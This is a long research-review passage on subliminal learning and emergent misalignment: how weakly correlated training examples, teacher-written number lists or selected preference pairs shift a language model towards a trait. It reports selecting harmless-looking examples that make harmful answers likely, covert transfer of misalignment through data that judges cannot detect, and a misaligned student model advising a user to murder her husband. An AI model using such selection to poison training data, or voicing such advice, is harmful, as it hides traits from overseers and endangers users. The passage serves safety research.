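A simple check suggests that the rows capture some of the histories' meaning. For each history, Golowich and colleagues found the other history with the most similar row. The opening of an article about an airstrip in Nigeria matched one about a Canadian air base that had become a municipal airport. Other matches were poor, such as a passage on airline deregulation matched with one about Green parties.

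To test whether the choice of futures mattered, they shuffled all the tokens among the futures, which turned them into nonsense. They then compared the approximations from real and nonsense futures at ranks from 10 to 322. The two sets of relations between histories mostly agreed, far more closely than random subspaces would. A weighted sum that reproduces a history's effect on nonsense therefore tends to reproduce its effect on real text.

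The relations are accurate enough to generate text. Golowich and colleagues wrote each of 50 Wikipedia openings as a weighted sum of other histories. After using the opening to fit the weights, they had OLMo-1b continue it for 15 tokens by combining only the model's logits after the other histories. The KL divergence from the model's normal predictions, added over the 15 tokens, was 2.85, compared with 4.95 when the histories were made of shuffled tokens. For comparison, the OLMo-1b checkpoint from the end of the first pretraining stage diverged from the final model by about 6.5. Weights fitted only to the first token after the opening gave a divergence of 10.8 even with ordinary histories, so the structure that the softmax bottleneck guarantees is not enough to explain the result.

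The relations between histories are also similar across models to some extent. For every pair of trained models, the subspaces that describe these relations overlapped much more than random subspaces did. The overlap was much weaker when one of the models was untrained.

### Do models share response vectors?

Aden-Ali and colleagues apply the log-linear form to system prompts, but the evidence for this use is weaker. Shetty, in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data and the Theory Behind Them*, puts system prompts in the rows and states that a rank of about 10,000 captures "the vast majority" of the matrix's structure. Syla and Li, in their notes on the same lecture, write "much of" it. Both cite Golowich and colleagues in support, whose rows were fragments of articles. An instruction such as "Always respond in Spanish" changes almost everything that follows, while the opening of an article about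 an airstrip may have little effect a hundred characters later. Low rank for article fragments makes low rank for system prompts plausible but does not establish it.

Syla and Li also assume that response vectors are roughly the same in different models and that fine-tuning mostly changes the state vector. If so, a list of numbers with a positive owl score in one model should tend to have a positive score in another.

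The overlap between models shows that histories are related to one another in similar ways, which is evidence about state vectors. Testing response vectors directly would require comparing futures, and models with different vocabularies do not have the same columns. Still, histories and futures are both pieces of text, so it would be odd if the similarity between models held for histories and not at all for futures.

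Experiments that train one model on data another model wrote or selected give mixed, indirect evidence about whether different models share response vectors. Anthropic reports that a model's preference for an animal did not reliably transfer through number lists to a student with a different base model. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o were an exception, probably because both started from the same checkpoint. But *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports that effects do transfer to different student models when the training data consists of ordinary preference pairs with high trait scores. Models may share response vectors for ordinary prose but differ on lists of arbitrary numbers, which carry little shared meaning. That would explain both results, though neither experiment measures the vectors.

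### How large the error is

The working figure of 10,000 dimensions goes well beyond the measurements, since the published KL errors cover only ranks up to 500. A matrix with 10,000 rows cannot test the figure, because its rank is at most 10,000 and an approximation of that rank would be perfect whatever the entries were. Aden-Ali and colleagues give the figure in their poster as a rule of thumb ("Think of d ∼ 10⁴"), and it is best read as a guess about matrices much larger than any that Golowich and colleagues computed. It would still be a drastic simplification, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁰⁰ possible texts of just 20 tokens.

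The remaining error is large compared with the effects the log-linear model has to explain. When errors are small, the KL divergence is about half the variance of the errors in the log-probabilities. OLMo-7b's divergence of 0.1 per token at rank 500 therefore means a typical error of about 0.45 in a token's log-probability. In the invented example, the owl prompt raised the log-probability of the whole list of numbers by 0.2. If the list has 20 tokens and their errors are independent, the error for the list is about 2, ten times the prompt's effect.

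Large datasets help if the errors are also independent from one list to the next. Over 10,000 lists, trait scores of 0.2 add up to 2,000, while the errors add up to only about 200. But independence is doubtful, because a low-rank approximation keeps the dimensions along which logits vary most over all the texts, and a fondness for owls has little effect on the logits for most texts. If part of the owl direction lies in the dropped dimensions, the errors for the lists could all be biased in the same direction, and adding more lists would not average them out.

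A trait score is the difference between two entries in the same column, so any error that the two rows share cancels out. Researchers can also compute trait scores directly from the language model, without finding any vectors. They need the log-linear model only to infer that making certain lists of numbers more probable also makes mentions of owls more frequent. An average error over Wikipedia text gives little idea of how accurate the log-linear model is for that inference.

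## How weak correlations add up to a change in behaviour

Most training examples are unrelated to owls or any other trait a tester might pick, and their trait scores are close to zero. Aden-Ali and colleagues argue that these small scores can still change a model's behaviour because training adds them up. They rely on the log-linear model and one assumption about what fine-tuning changes.

### Fine-tuning as a shift of the state vector

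The assumption is that response vectors hardly move during fine-tuning. Nearly all the change is then in φ(∅), the state vector of the model without a system prompt. Syla and Li present this as a working hypothesis, and the rest follows from it in a few lines. Write ψᵢ for the response vector of training example i, and Ψ for the sum of these vectors over the dataset. The objective of supervised fine-tuning becomes

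Σᵢ log Pr(rᵢ | pᵢ) ≈ Σᵢ ⟨φ(∅), ψᵢ⟩ = ⟨φ(∅), Ψ⟩

The dataset now affects training only through the single vector Ψ. The fastest way to increase an inner product with Ψ is to move along Ψ, so a short period of training changes φ(∅) by about ηΨ, where η is a small number. For a trait direction v = φ(s) − φ(∅), the inner product of this shift with v is

⟨ηΨ, v⟩ = η · Σᵢ ⟨ψᵢ, v⟩ ≈ η · (sum of the trait scores)

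If the trait scores add up to more than zero, fine-tuning moves the model towards the state the trait's system prompt would have put it in. Responses that the system prompt favours should then become more probable, even for prompts that aren't in the dataset. This can happen even if no example mentions the trait and nearly half of the examples have negative scores.

The derivation leaves out the correction that makes probabilities sum to one. Without this correction, the objective has no maximum, because it grows without limit as φ(∅) gets longer in the direction of Ψ. With the correction, each example contributes its response vector minus the average response vector of the model's current answers to the same prompt.

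The correction also changes the trait score above which an example pushes towards the trait and below which it pushes away. This threshold is the average score of the model's own answers, which is always negative unless the system prompt changes nothing. An example with a score of zero therefore pushes slightly towards the trait.

A harder problem is that the optimiser moves φ(∅) only indirectly, by changing the model's weights, and this may make some directions easy to reach and others nearly impossible. The direction of Ψ also depends on how we split the log-probabilities into state vectors and response vectors, although the sum of trait scores does not. A positive sum is therefore a good reason to expect a shift towards the trait, but it doesn't guarantee one.

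### The same push from ten contexts

In the toy model with the tokens "yes" and "no", small effects can accumulate quickly. Training one context to a gap of 5 opened a gap of only 0.5 in the other context.

Now suppose there are ten training contexts, each with a feature vector of length 1. Each vector is the sum of 0.1 times the test context's vector and a part that is orthogonal to the test context's vector and to the other nine such parts. Each training vector then has an inner product of 0.1 with the test vector and 0.01 with any other training vector, so the training contexts look almost unrelated to the test context and to one another.

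We train the model to say "yes" in all ten contexts. By symmetry, training adds the same multiple c of each context's feature vector to the weights that separate "yes" from "no". In each training context, the logit gap between "yes" and "no" gets c from that context's own vector and 0.01c from each of the other nine, for a total of 1.09c. To reach a gap of 5, c must be about 4.59. The test context gets 0.1c from each of the ten vectors, so its gap is c, or about 4.59. This gives "yes" a probability of 99% there, compared with 62% after training on one context.

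With a hundred such contexts, the test gap would be about 25, five times the gap in any training context. The component that all the contexts share is an efficient way to fit them together, so training relies on it more as the number of contexts grows.

The result depends on the signs of the contributions. If we train five of the ten contexts towards "yes" and five towards "no", the contributions cancel and the test context stays at 50%. With six towards "yes" and four towards "no", the test gap is 0.9 and "yes" has a probability of 71%.

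### Consistent and random correlations

Real examples vary much more than these ten contexts. Suppose each example's correlation with some trait direction is drawn from a normal distribution with a mean of 0.02 and a standard deviation of 1. About 50.8% of examples then push towards the trait and 49.2% push away from it. Nobody would notice this imbalance by reading the data.

If the examples are independent, the consistent part of the sum grows in proportion to their number n, while the random part grows only with √n. Their ratio is a signal-to-noise ratio, equal to 0.02 · √n:

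| Examples | Consistent part | Typical random part | Ratio | Chance of a shift away from the trait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20 | 32 | 0.6 | 26% |
| 10,000 | 200 | 100 | 2 | 2% |
| 100,000 | 2,000 | 316 | 6.3 | less than one in a billion |

With 1,000 examples, chance affects the shift more than the bias does, but with 100,000 the direction of the shift is practically certain. Training on the same examples again doesn't improve the ratio of bias to chance, since it increases the effects of both by the same factor.

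Many datasets have recurring topics, templates or authors, so the random parts of different examples can be slightly correlated. If they were independent, the ratio at 10,000 examples would be 2. A correlation of only 0.001 lowers it to 0.6, and more data of the same kind would not raise it above 0.63.

Keeping only the 10% of examples with the highest correlations raises the average from 0.02 to nearly 1.8, so a thousand selected examples push towards the trait as strongly as almost 90,000 unselected ones.

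The sum of the random parts is small along any direction we choose in advance, but large overall. Suppose the vectors have 10,000 dimensions and each example's random part has a standard deviation of 1 in each. For 10,000 examples, the random part of the sum is about 100 along any such direction, but its total length is about 10,000, compared with 200 for the consistent part. Training on this dataset therefore moves the model a long way, and nearly all of the movement is unrelated to the trait.

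If a tester checks 1,000 traits that have no consistent correlation with the data, about 23 of them will by chance receive a push of at least 200, as large as the consistent one. Retraining on a fresh sample from the same source would expose these chance pushes, because only a consistent correlation should reappear. Retraining on the same examples with a different random seed would not expose them.

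This arithmetic doesn't require the log-probability matrix to have low rank. *Subliminal Effects* (2026), a set of slides from a Stanford reading group, ends with the question of whether low rank or something else explains these effects. Low rank may contribute mainly by making the correlations large enough to matter. The cosine of the angle between two random vectors in d dimensions is typically about 1/√d, which is 0.01 for 10,000 dimensions and 0.00001 for ten billion. If 10,000 dimensions are enough to describe all responses, unrelated texts will almost always overlap a little. Aden-Ali and colleagues make the same point informally, saying they expect most examples to have a small positive or negative correlation with any given behaviour.

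### A theorem for preference pairs

The argument is cleaner for preference pairs. When β is close to zero, all pairs keep nearly the same weight in the DPO gradient, and training simply raises the log-probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one. Each pair contributes the difference vector

δᵢ = ψ(pᵢ, rᵢ⁺) − ψ(pᵢ, rᵢ⁻)

The correction for probabilities cancels, and the pair's trait score is approximately ⟨v, δᵢ⟩.

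Aden-Ali and colleagues proved a theorem about DPO on pairs with high trait scores, which Shetty states informally. It compares two numbers for each pair. The training margin is how much further the chosen response is ahead of the rejected one, in log-probability, in the fine-tuned student than in the reference model. The prompted margin is how much further ahead it is when the reference model receives the trait's system prompt. In the log-linear model,

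training margin ≈ ⟨φ_student(∅) − φ_ref(∅), δᵢ⟩

prompted margin ≈ ⟨φ_ref(s) − φ_ref(∅), δᵢ⟩

Here φ always stands for a state and ψ for a response. Shetty's slides on the theorem swap the two letters.

The theorem assumes that the teacher, which scores the pairs, is close to the reference model, that the log-linear approximation holds with fixed response vectors, and that these vectors meet some mild conditions. Under these assumptions, any student that comes close to minimising the DPO loss on the selected pairs has training margins with a "constant correlation" to the prompted margins, meaning that the correlation stays above some fixed positive number. Fine-tuning without a system prompt therefore moves the student in roughly the same direction as the system prompt would have moved the reference model.

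This improves on the earlier derivation because it applies to the end result of training, not just a short period of it. But a correlation doesn't measure scale. If every training margin were a hundredth of the corresponding prompted margin, the correlation would be perfect, but the student might still never mention an owl. The informal statement also gives no value for the constant. A correlation of 0.2 would satisfy it, although the prompted margins would then account for only 4% of the variation in the training margins.

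### What fails without each assumption

If the teacher differs from the reference model, its scores measure correlation with the wrong direction. Suppose both models have the same response vectors, but their trait directions for the owl prompt have a cosine of 0.5. A push along the teacher's direction is then only half as effective along the student's. If the two directions are orthogonal, selection doesn't strengthen the trait. In practice, the teacher and student don't seem to need to be as close as the theorem suggests. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* confirms that DPO on pairs selected this way strengthens the trait compared with both the original model and a model trained on random pairs. The effect also carries over to other student models, which the theorem doesn't cover unless they are close to the teacher.

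Scores from before training can predict behaviour after it because the response vectors stay fixed. If the vector for "I really love owls" turned far enough during training, its inner product with Ψ could become negative, and further training on the same data would then make the model less likely to favour owls.

The first-order approximation for small training steps gives the assumption some support. The gradient of a response's log-probability acts as a response vector with one entry for each weight, and the weight change Δθ acts as the shift in the state. These gradients stay fixed as long as the fine-tuned model remains close to its linear approximation, and Rahimi Afzal and colleagues derived an upper bound on the distance between the two. But a system prompt changes the model's input, not its weights, so the bound cannot show that fine-tuning can produce a counterpart to the shift caused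 by an owl prompt, which the log-linear model has to assume.

The mild conditions on the response vectors concern how spread out the data is. If the difference vectors cover all directions evenly, the correlation between the two sets of margins equals the cosine between the two state shifts, so agreement on the training pairs extends to new responses. If the pairs differ in only one respect, the correlation can be high even when the state shifts are very different. For example, every difference vector might point along a single politeness axis, while the owl prompt makes the model's answers slightly more polite and much more favourable to owls. Training on the politest pairs then gives margins that correlate perfectly with the prompted ones, but the student only becomes more polite, and its answers about animals don't change.

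According to Aden-Ali and colleagues, supervised datasets may respond less well to selection because they are often less diverse and all of their response vectors also point towards some other behaviour, such as answering in the style of a helpful assistant. Taking the difference between two responses to the same prompt removes much of what they have in common.

Selection can still work well on supervised data. *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work in which researchers picked 100 harmless-looking examples whose gradients aligned with those of harmful responses and pointed away from those of safe ones. After fine-tuning on these examples, attempts to get harmful answers succeeded more than 70% of the time, compared with 13% after fine-tuning on 100 random examples.

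### How much of the insecure-code result this explains

The argument can be applied to insecure code by treating malice as the trait and describing it in a system prompt. When a user asks for ordinary code, the malicious system prompt should make a response with a hidden security hole much more probable, so that response gets a high trait score. When a user asks for insecure code to show to a class, a helpful model would write the same code anyway, so the system prompt should raise its probability only a little. The response vector depends on the user's prompt as well as the response, so identical code can push a model toward malice by different amounts. This would explain why the educational control dataset had so little effect on answers to the standard test questions.

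Reddy and colleagues found a related pattern in gradients. They collected harmful answers to questions unrelated to code from two models that Betley's insecure-code data had made misaligned. They then measured how closely the gradients of 6,000 insecure and 6,000 secure coding examples aligned with the gradients of those answers. A random insecure example aligned more closely than a random secure one 60.4% of the time in a Qwen coding model and 86.5% of the time in Mistral Small, where chance would give 50%.

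The Qwen figure of 60.4% reflects a weak but consistent difference, which adds up over many examples. If the scores are normally distributed with equal spread, the two averages differ by 0.37 standard deviations. Over the full datasets, the difference between the totals would be about 20 times as large as its random variation, provided that the examples are independent. However, both models had already been trained on insecure code, which may have created some of this alignment.

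Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, avoided this problem by measuring the first training step of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Nadaf paired a misaligned answer with an aligned one for each of a set of unrelated questions, then computed how much the step would raise the log-probability of the misaligned answer relative to the aligned one. Insecure code pushed towards the misaligned answers about 7% more strongly than the same code with an educational framing, and its push was stronger in 69% of the groups of questions.

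The same measurements contain a surprise. The table gives the cosine between each first step and the direction in weight space that most favours the misaligned answers:

| Training text | Cosine |
|---|---|
| Insecure code with its link to the prompts destroyed | 0.0316 |
| Ordinary harmless chat | 0.0233 |
| Insecure code | 0.0192 |
| None (random direction) | 0.0000029 |

All the real text pushed towards the misaligned answers, and harmless chat pushed harder than insecure code. A positive correlation with a trait is therefore not enough to identify a dataset as dangerous. Much of the correlation may come from something that all text shares, which Nadaf did not identify.

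The first step predicted the effect of later training fairly well. Across the groups of questions, its effect correlated at 0.77 to 0.80 with the actual change in the log-probability margin, and the correlation was almost the same after 20 steps as after 375. Nearly fixed response vectors would produce this stability. But the forecast mostly identified questions on which any fine-tuning moves the model, and the small difference between the two framings did not show up in behaviour. After 375 steps, 1.8% to 5.2% of the insecure-code models' answers were misaligned, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% for the educational models.

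An intervention by Nadaf gives better evidence for a shared trait direction. Nadaf had the original model read identical responses under two system prompts, one describing a reckless speaker and the other a cautious one, and extracted the main differences in its internal activations. These differences are closely related to the trait direction φ(s) − φ(∅). When Nadaf removed them from the activations throughout fine-tuning on bad advice, the share of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions made no difference. Adding them to the original model without fine-tuning made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned. Removing them also prevented the model from learning the narrow behaviour in the training data, so part of the drop in misaligned answers could be due to a general failure to learn.

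The log-linear model represents fine-tuning as one shift that applies to every prompt. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports something similar inside models. Narrow fine-tuning changed the activations for training prompts and for unrelated test prompts in moderately to highly similar ways. The activations that a question produced before fine-tuning also predicted how aligned the answers to it would be afterwards. This fits the idea that the training data determines the shift and a fixed property of each question determines how much the shift affects the answers.

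### Size, thresholds and interactions

The sum of trait scores gives the direction of the shift but not its distance, which depends on the learning rate, the number of steps and how quickly the model fits the examples. Nadaf also examined the complete weight changes of three models that became broadly misaligned after training on bad medical, financial or sports advice. These changes were five to seven times less correlated with the misaligned answers than the change from a single training step on insecure code. A long shift with a weak correlation can evidently matter more than a short one with a stronger correlation.

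The logistic curve can make a steady change look like a threshold, although the argument doesn't include one. Suppose a trait initially appears in 0.1% of responses and every 1,000 examples add 1 to its log-odds. The trait then appears in 2% of responses after 3,000 examples, 29% after 6,000, and 89% after 9,000. A tester would see almost nothing and then a rapid rise, although each example contributed equally. To predict when the rise will come, the tester needs to know how much each example adds to the log-odds, which the sum of trait scores doesn't provide.

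Adding up scores also leaves out how examples affect one another. Once a model has learned a pattern, further examples of it contribute less because the model's errors on them have shrunk. Variety can therefore matter more than quantity, as it does with the ten contexts. But Nadaf found an interaction beyond this. With the total amount of bad data fixed, spreading it over four subjects caused more misalignment than combining the weight changes of separately trained models, even after allowing for the effect of variety in harmless data.

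Nadaf contrasts two explanations of why narrow training has broad effects. In one, small side effects of learning the narrow task accumulate. In the other, the bad examples are evidence of the kind of author the model is imitating, and bad advice on several subjects is stronger evidence of a bad author than the same amount on one. The result on mixed data favours the second. The log-linear argument has elements of both, since the trait direction exists before training and the examples add up along it, but a plain sum cannot give four subjects together a larger effect than the total of their separate effects.

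The argument also cannot predict misalignment that appears mainly under a particular system prompt, such as the Python-string instruction that Dubiński and colleagues used, because it describes how fine-tuning moves φ(∅) but not how it moves φ(s) for any other system prompt s.

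## Training on text from a model that has a trait

If a model with a trait writes the training data, the sign of the summed trait scores is no longer due to chance. The sum is positive on average, even when the text contains only numbers. The best-known example is the owl experiment, which predates this argument.

### The number-sequence experiment

Cloud and colleagues announced the effect in July 2025 under the name subliminal learning, and *Nature* published a later version in April 2026. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, largely followed the original procedure, which has four steps:

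1. A system prompt tells the teacher that it loves an animal, thinks about it all the time and should let this love show in its answers.
2. The teacher continues sequences such as "378, 232, 489, 550" with more random three-digit numbers.
3. A filter removes every reply that has the wrong format or contains anything besides numbers and separators.
4. A second copy of the original model, the student, trains on the remaining prompts and replies without the teacher's system prompt. Testers then ask for its favourite animal in many different wordings.

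In the GPT-4.1 experiment, the student named the owl more than 60% of the time, according to Live Science's *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'* (2026). Students trained on numbers from a neutral teacher named it 12% of the time, so training on numbers alone doesn't explain the difference, which is at least 2.4 in log-odds. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found a larger effect for cats in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, reported in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. The rate rose from 2.0% to an average of 67.7% over six runs, or by about 4.6 in log-odds. The runs varied a good deal, and the 95% confidence interval for the average is 49% to 86%.

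Blank and colleagues tested whether the numbers carry the trait through a code, such as extra nines for a cat's nine lives, or 99, 97 and 116, the character codes that spell "cat". They had another language model look for such associations and removed the lists it flagged, and the students still learned the trait. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026) describes further checks from the original work. Language models acting as judges could not identify the animal from the numbers, and neither could a model with hundreds or thousands of the training examples in its prompt. The information seems to be useful only to a model that trains on it. Shuffling the numbers within each reply eliminated the effect, so the order of the numbers matters as well as how often each one occurs.

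Subliminal learning works through computer code and written-out reasoning as well as numbers. Blank and colleagues also reproduced a transfer through ordinary prose, using a general instruction dataset paraphrased by a teacher with a preference for tigers. The traits that transfer also vary widely. One student trained on numbers from a teacher with a pirate persona introduced itself with "Aye matey, I be Captain Jack". In the *Nature* study, a student of a misaligned teacher told a user who had "had enough" of her husband that the best solution was to murder him in his sleep, according to Live Science.

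The teacher and student need the same base model, and being from the same model family is not enough. When Blank and colleagues trained four other sizes of Qwen2.5 on the cat numbers from the 7-billion-parameter model, the cat rates changed by between −3.7 and +0.7 percentage points. Even with a shared base model, some traits do not transfer. Nief and colleagues note that the original experiments with Qwen found transfer only for cats, penguins, pandas and phoenixes, although other animals worked with different training settings.

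### Why the teacher's samples carry the trait

Let P(r) be the probability that the original model gives reply r to a request for numbers, and Q(r) the probability of the same reply with the owl system prompt in place. The owl score of r is log Q(r) − log P(r). The teacher draws its replies from Q, so their average score is

E[trait score] = Σᵣ Q(r) · log( Q(r) / P(r) ) = KL(Q ‖ P)

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence again, now between the prompted and the unprompted model. It is never negative. Since log x ≤ x − 1 for every positive x,

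−KL(Q ‖ P) = Σᵣ Q(r) · log( P(r) / Q(r) ) ≤ Σᵣ ( P(r) − Q(r) ) = 0

The two sides are equal only if the system prompt leaves every probability unchanged. This is true whatever the replies are about. If the owl prompt makes some lists more probable, those lists have positive owl scores, and the teacher writes more of them.

Suppose each token is one of two digits, both with a probability of 50%, and the owl prompt moves one of them to 52%. The average score per token is

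0.52 · log(0.52/0.50) + 0.48 · log(0.48/0.50) ≈ 0.0008

in nats, the unit of log-probability when the logarithms are natural. A dataset of 10,000 lists with 30 tokens each has 300,000 tokens, which carry about 240 nats in total. Chance moves this total by only about 22. A single list is a different matter. Its average score is 0.024 with a standard deviation of 0.22, and nearly half of the owl teacher's lists have negative owl scores.

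For small shifts, the divergence grows with the square of the shift. If the owl prompt moved the digit's probability to only 51%, each token would contribute a quarter as much divergence, and the dataset would need four times as many tokens to reach the same total.

A list pushes towards owls if its owl score is higher than the average for the original model's own lists. That average is −KL(P ‖ Q), or about −0.0008 per token in the example. The teacher's lists average about 0.0008 per token, so they push towards owls by the difference, about 0.0016 per token.

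We can also ask why the student ends up with owls and not eagles. Write Q′ for the model's distribution under an eagle prompt. The owl teacher's lists have an average eagle score of

KL(Q ‖ P) − KL(Q ‖ Q′)

The subtracted term is never negative, so no other system prompt can score higher on average than the teacher's. Another prompt may score almost as high, though. If the owl and eagle prompts change the numbers in nearly the same way, the data will push the student towards both.

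Filtering weakens the guarantee. Suppose 95% of the original model's replies pass the filter but only 80% of the owl teacher's do, because the teacher often mentions owls. Keeping only the replies that pass adds log(0.80/0.95), or −0.17, to the average score of a reply, which would outweigh the 0.024 in the example. But the same −0.17 appears in the owl scores of equally filtered lists from a neutral teacher, so it cancels when testers compare the two students. This is another reason to prefer that comparison to comparing one student before and after training.

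Real shifts can be much larger than two percentage points. Blank and colleagues scored a cat teacher's number lists with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and found that the cat prompt raised their log-probability by an average of 0.141 nats per token. A two-way choice would have to shift from 50% to 76% to produce the same average gain. The total would be about 42,000 nats over 300,000 tokens. Much of this gain may be unrelated to cats, since any emphatic system prompt is likely to change how a model writes lists.

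### The theorem on one small step

Even with a positive total, a student could in principle learn only the number habits. Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that limits this possibility for a single training step, and Zhang and Chen (2026) restate its core in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*.

The teacher and student start from the same weights θ₀, and the teacher then moves to θ₀ + Δ. Let J be the matrix of derivatives of the outputs on the student's training inputs with respect to the weights, taken at θ₀. For small Δ, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about JΔ. If the student minimises the squared difference, its first gradient step is

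δ = ε · JᵀJΔ

where ε is a small positive number. The inner product of this step with the teacher's own change is

⟨δ, Δ⟩ = ε · ‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0

The student therefore never moves away from the teacher, whatever the training inputs are. Suppose the teacher got its trait from one small gradient step on some loss L, so that Δ = −η · ∇L(θ₀). To first order, the student's step changes L by −(ε/η) · ‖JΔ‖², which is zero or negative, so the student improves at the teacher's task or stays the same, without seeing any examples of it.

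When a student learns a language model's full next-token probabilities, JᵀJ is replaced by the Fisher matrix, which measures how strongly each direction changes those probabilities. Training on sampled tokens instead of the full probabilities adds noise to the same step, as *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (Chen, Ding and colleagues, 2026) shows for steering vectors.

The student and teacher must start from the same weights. Otherwise, the gap between their outputs would mostly reflect the difference between their starting weights. The steps must also be small, and JΔ must not be zero, which means that the teacher's change must affect some of the outputs that the student copies.

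Researchers usually test the theorem on small image classifiers. The network has one output for each of the ten handwritten digits and a few auxiliary outputs with no assigned meaning. The teacher learns to classify digits through the digit outputs. The student, which starts from the same random weights, learns only to match the teacher's auxiliary outputs on images of random noise.

*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) explains this case with the kernel from the one-step formula. Training the teacher on a labelled digit changes its auxiliary outputs through a kernel matrix. When the student copies those outputs, its answer for the digit changes through the transpose of the same matrix. The product of a matrix and its transpose has no negative eigenvalues, so the change cannot move the student's answer away from the correct label. If the two networks had different starting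 weights, the two matrices would not match, and the student's answer could move toward or away from the correct label.

*Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) tracks how well the gradients of the copying task and the digit task align over full training runs, rather than in a single step. The experiment used 100 random seeds and three auxiliary outputs. The students classified 55% of the test digits correctly on average, compared with 10% for guessing. The cosine between the two gradients averaged only 0.0075 and was negative at 22% of the steps. To test whether such a weak alignment mattered, Kitkana and Arora removed the part of each step that helped with digits. Accuracy fell to 10%, but the students copied the auxiliary outputs as well as before. In this setting, nearly all the transfer came from a slight bias toward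 the digit task that accumulated over many small steps.

The condition that the teacher's outputs reveal its change can also fail in practice. Zhang and Chen trained networks on both digits and pictures of clothing, then taught the teacher to confuse trousers with sandals. Students started from the same network, as it was before the teacher learned this confusion, and copied only the teacher's digit outputs on digit images. A narrow fully connected network picked up about 41% of the teacher's confusion, and a convolutional network picked up almost none. In the auxiliary-output experiments, students also did worse once the teacher had moved too far from the shared starting point for the linear approximation to be accurate.

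The theorem does not cover the best-known experiment on language models, in which the owl teacher got its trait from a system prompt. A prompt leaves the weights unchanged, so Δ is zero. The theorem does apply, approximately, to a teacher that gets its trait from fine-tuning. Blank and colleagues made one by training Qwen on 400 questions and answers about loving cats, and its student named cats 19.2% of the time, much less often than students of the prompted teacher. To extend the theorem to prompted teachers, we would have to assume, much as in the log-linear model, that some small change in the weights has about the same effect as the prompt.

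### Entangled tokens

The KL argument gives the total signal in a dataset but doesn't explain where in the data it is or how it affects the model's answers about animals. In August 2025, Amir Zur and colleagues proposed an explanation based on the softmax bottleneck, which forces the vectors of unrelated tokens to overlap. Hadley and Gultepe give "owl" and "087" as an example of two tokens entangled in this way. A prompt that raises the logit of "owl" also raises the logit of "087", so the owl teacher writes "087" a little more often. Training on "087" then raises the student's logit for "owl". Zur and colleagues supported the explanation by showing that certain number tokens raise the logits of certain animals, and vice versa.

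The token entanglement account is simple and easy to test, but it has not held up well as a full explanation. If training just made the token "cat" more probable everywhere, the student should also name the cat when asked for its least favourite animal, but Blank and colleagues point out that it never does. The shuffling control also counts against the account, because shuffled lists contain the same tokens in the same quantities. In the most direct test, Simon Schrodi and colleagues trained students only on tokens that were not entangled with the animal, and the trait still transferred.

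### Divergence tokens

Schrodi and colleagues locate the signal in what they call divergence tokens. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) defines these as positions in a sequence where teachers with different biases would choose different continuations. For example, a teacher biased toward owls and one biased toward eagles would write the same next digit after most prefixes, but occasionally they would write different ones. According to Nief and colleagues, the trait no longer transferred when the researchers left these tokens out of the training loss.

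This fits the KL calculation well. The divergence for a whole reply is the expected sum of the divergences at each position, and positions where the system prompt doesn't change the probabilities add zero. An average of 0.0008 per token could therefore come from a shift of two percentage points at every position, or from a shift of nine points at one position in twenty and none elsewhere. Similarly, only positions where the owl and eagle teachers differ contribute to KL(Q ‖ Q′), the term that separates one animal from another.

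A dataset can carry a trait even without a teacher. In *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, Long and Paulo (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on lists of uniformly random numbers drawn by a program. They trained one student on all the numbers, then used gradients to predict whether training on each number token would make that student more or less likely to name the elephant. Next, they trained fresh students on the same lists but left out of the loss the 27% of tokens predicted to reduce that likelihood most. These students named the elephant 80% of the time, compared with 17% for the original model. Leaving out the tokens predicted to increase the likelihood most brought the rate close to zero, and leaving out random tokens made little difference.

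To see whether a few special tokens were responsible, Long and Paulo ranked all the tokens and left out one tenth at a time. The elephant rate rose steadily, from 1% without the most favourable tenth to 50% without the least favourable, so nearly every number slightly raised or lowered the rate. A small set of tokens may dominate in a teacher's data because the teacher changes only a few of its choices, not because other tokens can't carry a signal.

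Neither account explains how the student gets from numbers to a general liking for an animal.

### A single steering vector

Blank and colleagues argue that both the teacher's system prompt and the student's fine-tuning mainly add one vector to the model's activations. They measure these in the residual stream, the running vector that each layer of a transformer reads and adds to. Write h for its value at a given layer, and x for a prompt that asks for numbers. The two vectors are

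v_teacher = average over x of [ h_original(trait prompt, x) − h_original(neutral prompt, x) ]

v_student = average over x of [ h_student(neutral prompt, x) − h_original(neutral prompt, x) ]

The teacher vector is the average effect of the trait's system prompt on the original model, and the student vector is the average effect of fine-tuning. During the first 1,000 training steps, the student's change aligned increasingly with the teacher vector. For students trained on a neutral teacher's numbers, the cosine between the two stayed at about 0.1. Teacher and student vectors for different animals probably overlap somewhat because both come from the same number prompts. After Blank and colleagues subtracted the part that all traits shared, the cosine between teacher and student vectors was still high for the same trait but near zero for different traits.

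Alignment alone could be a side effect, so they also tested whether each vector was necessary and sufficient for the trait:

| Intervention | Result |
|---|---|
| Remove v_teacher from the prompted teacher while it writes the numbers | The student learns almost nothing of the trait |
| Add v_teacher to the original model, with no trait prompt, and use it as the teacher | The student learns the trait |
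| Reset the student's activations along v_student to the original model's values | More than half of the trait behaviour disappears |
| Add v_student to the original model, with no fine-tuning | The model shows the trait |

The results are stronger for the teacher than for the student. In Qwen, adding the student vector did not fully reproduce the students' preference for cats, and removing the vector did not fully eliminate that preference. The researchers also chose the layer and strength separately for each test and model, which makes positive results more likely. They don't claim that the vector explains everything. But the same four tests gave similar results for code, paraphrased text and the fine-tuned teacher.

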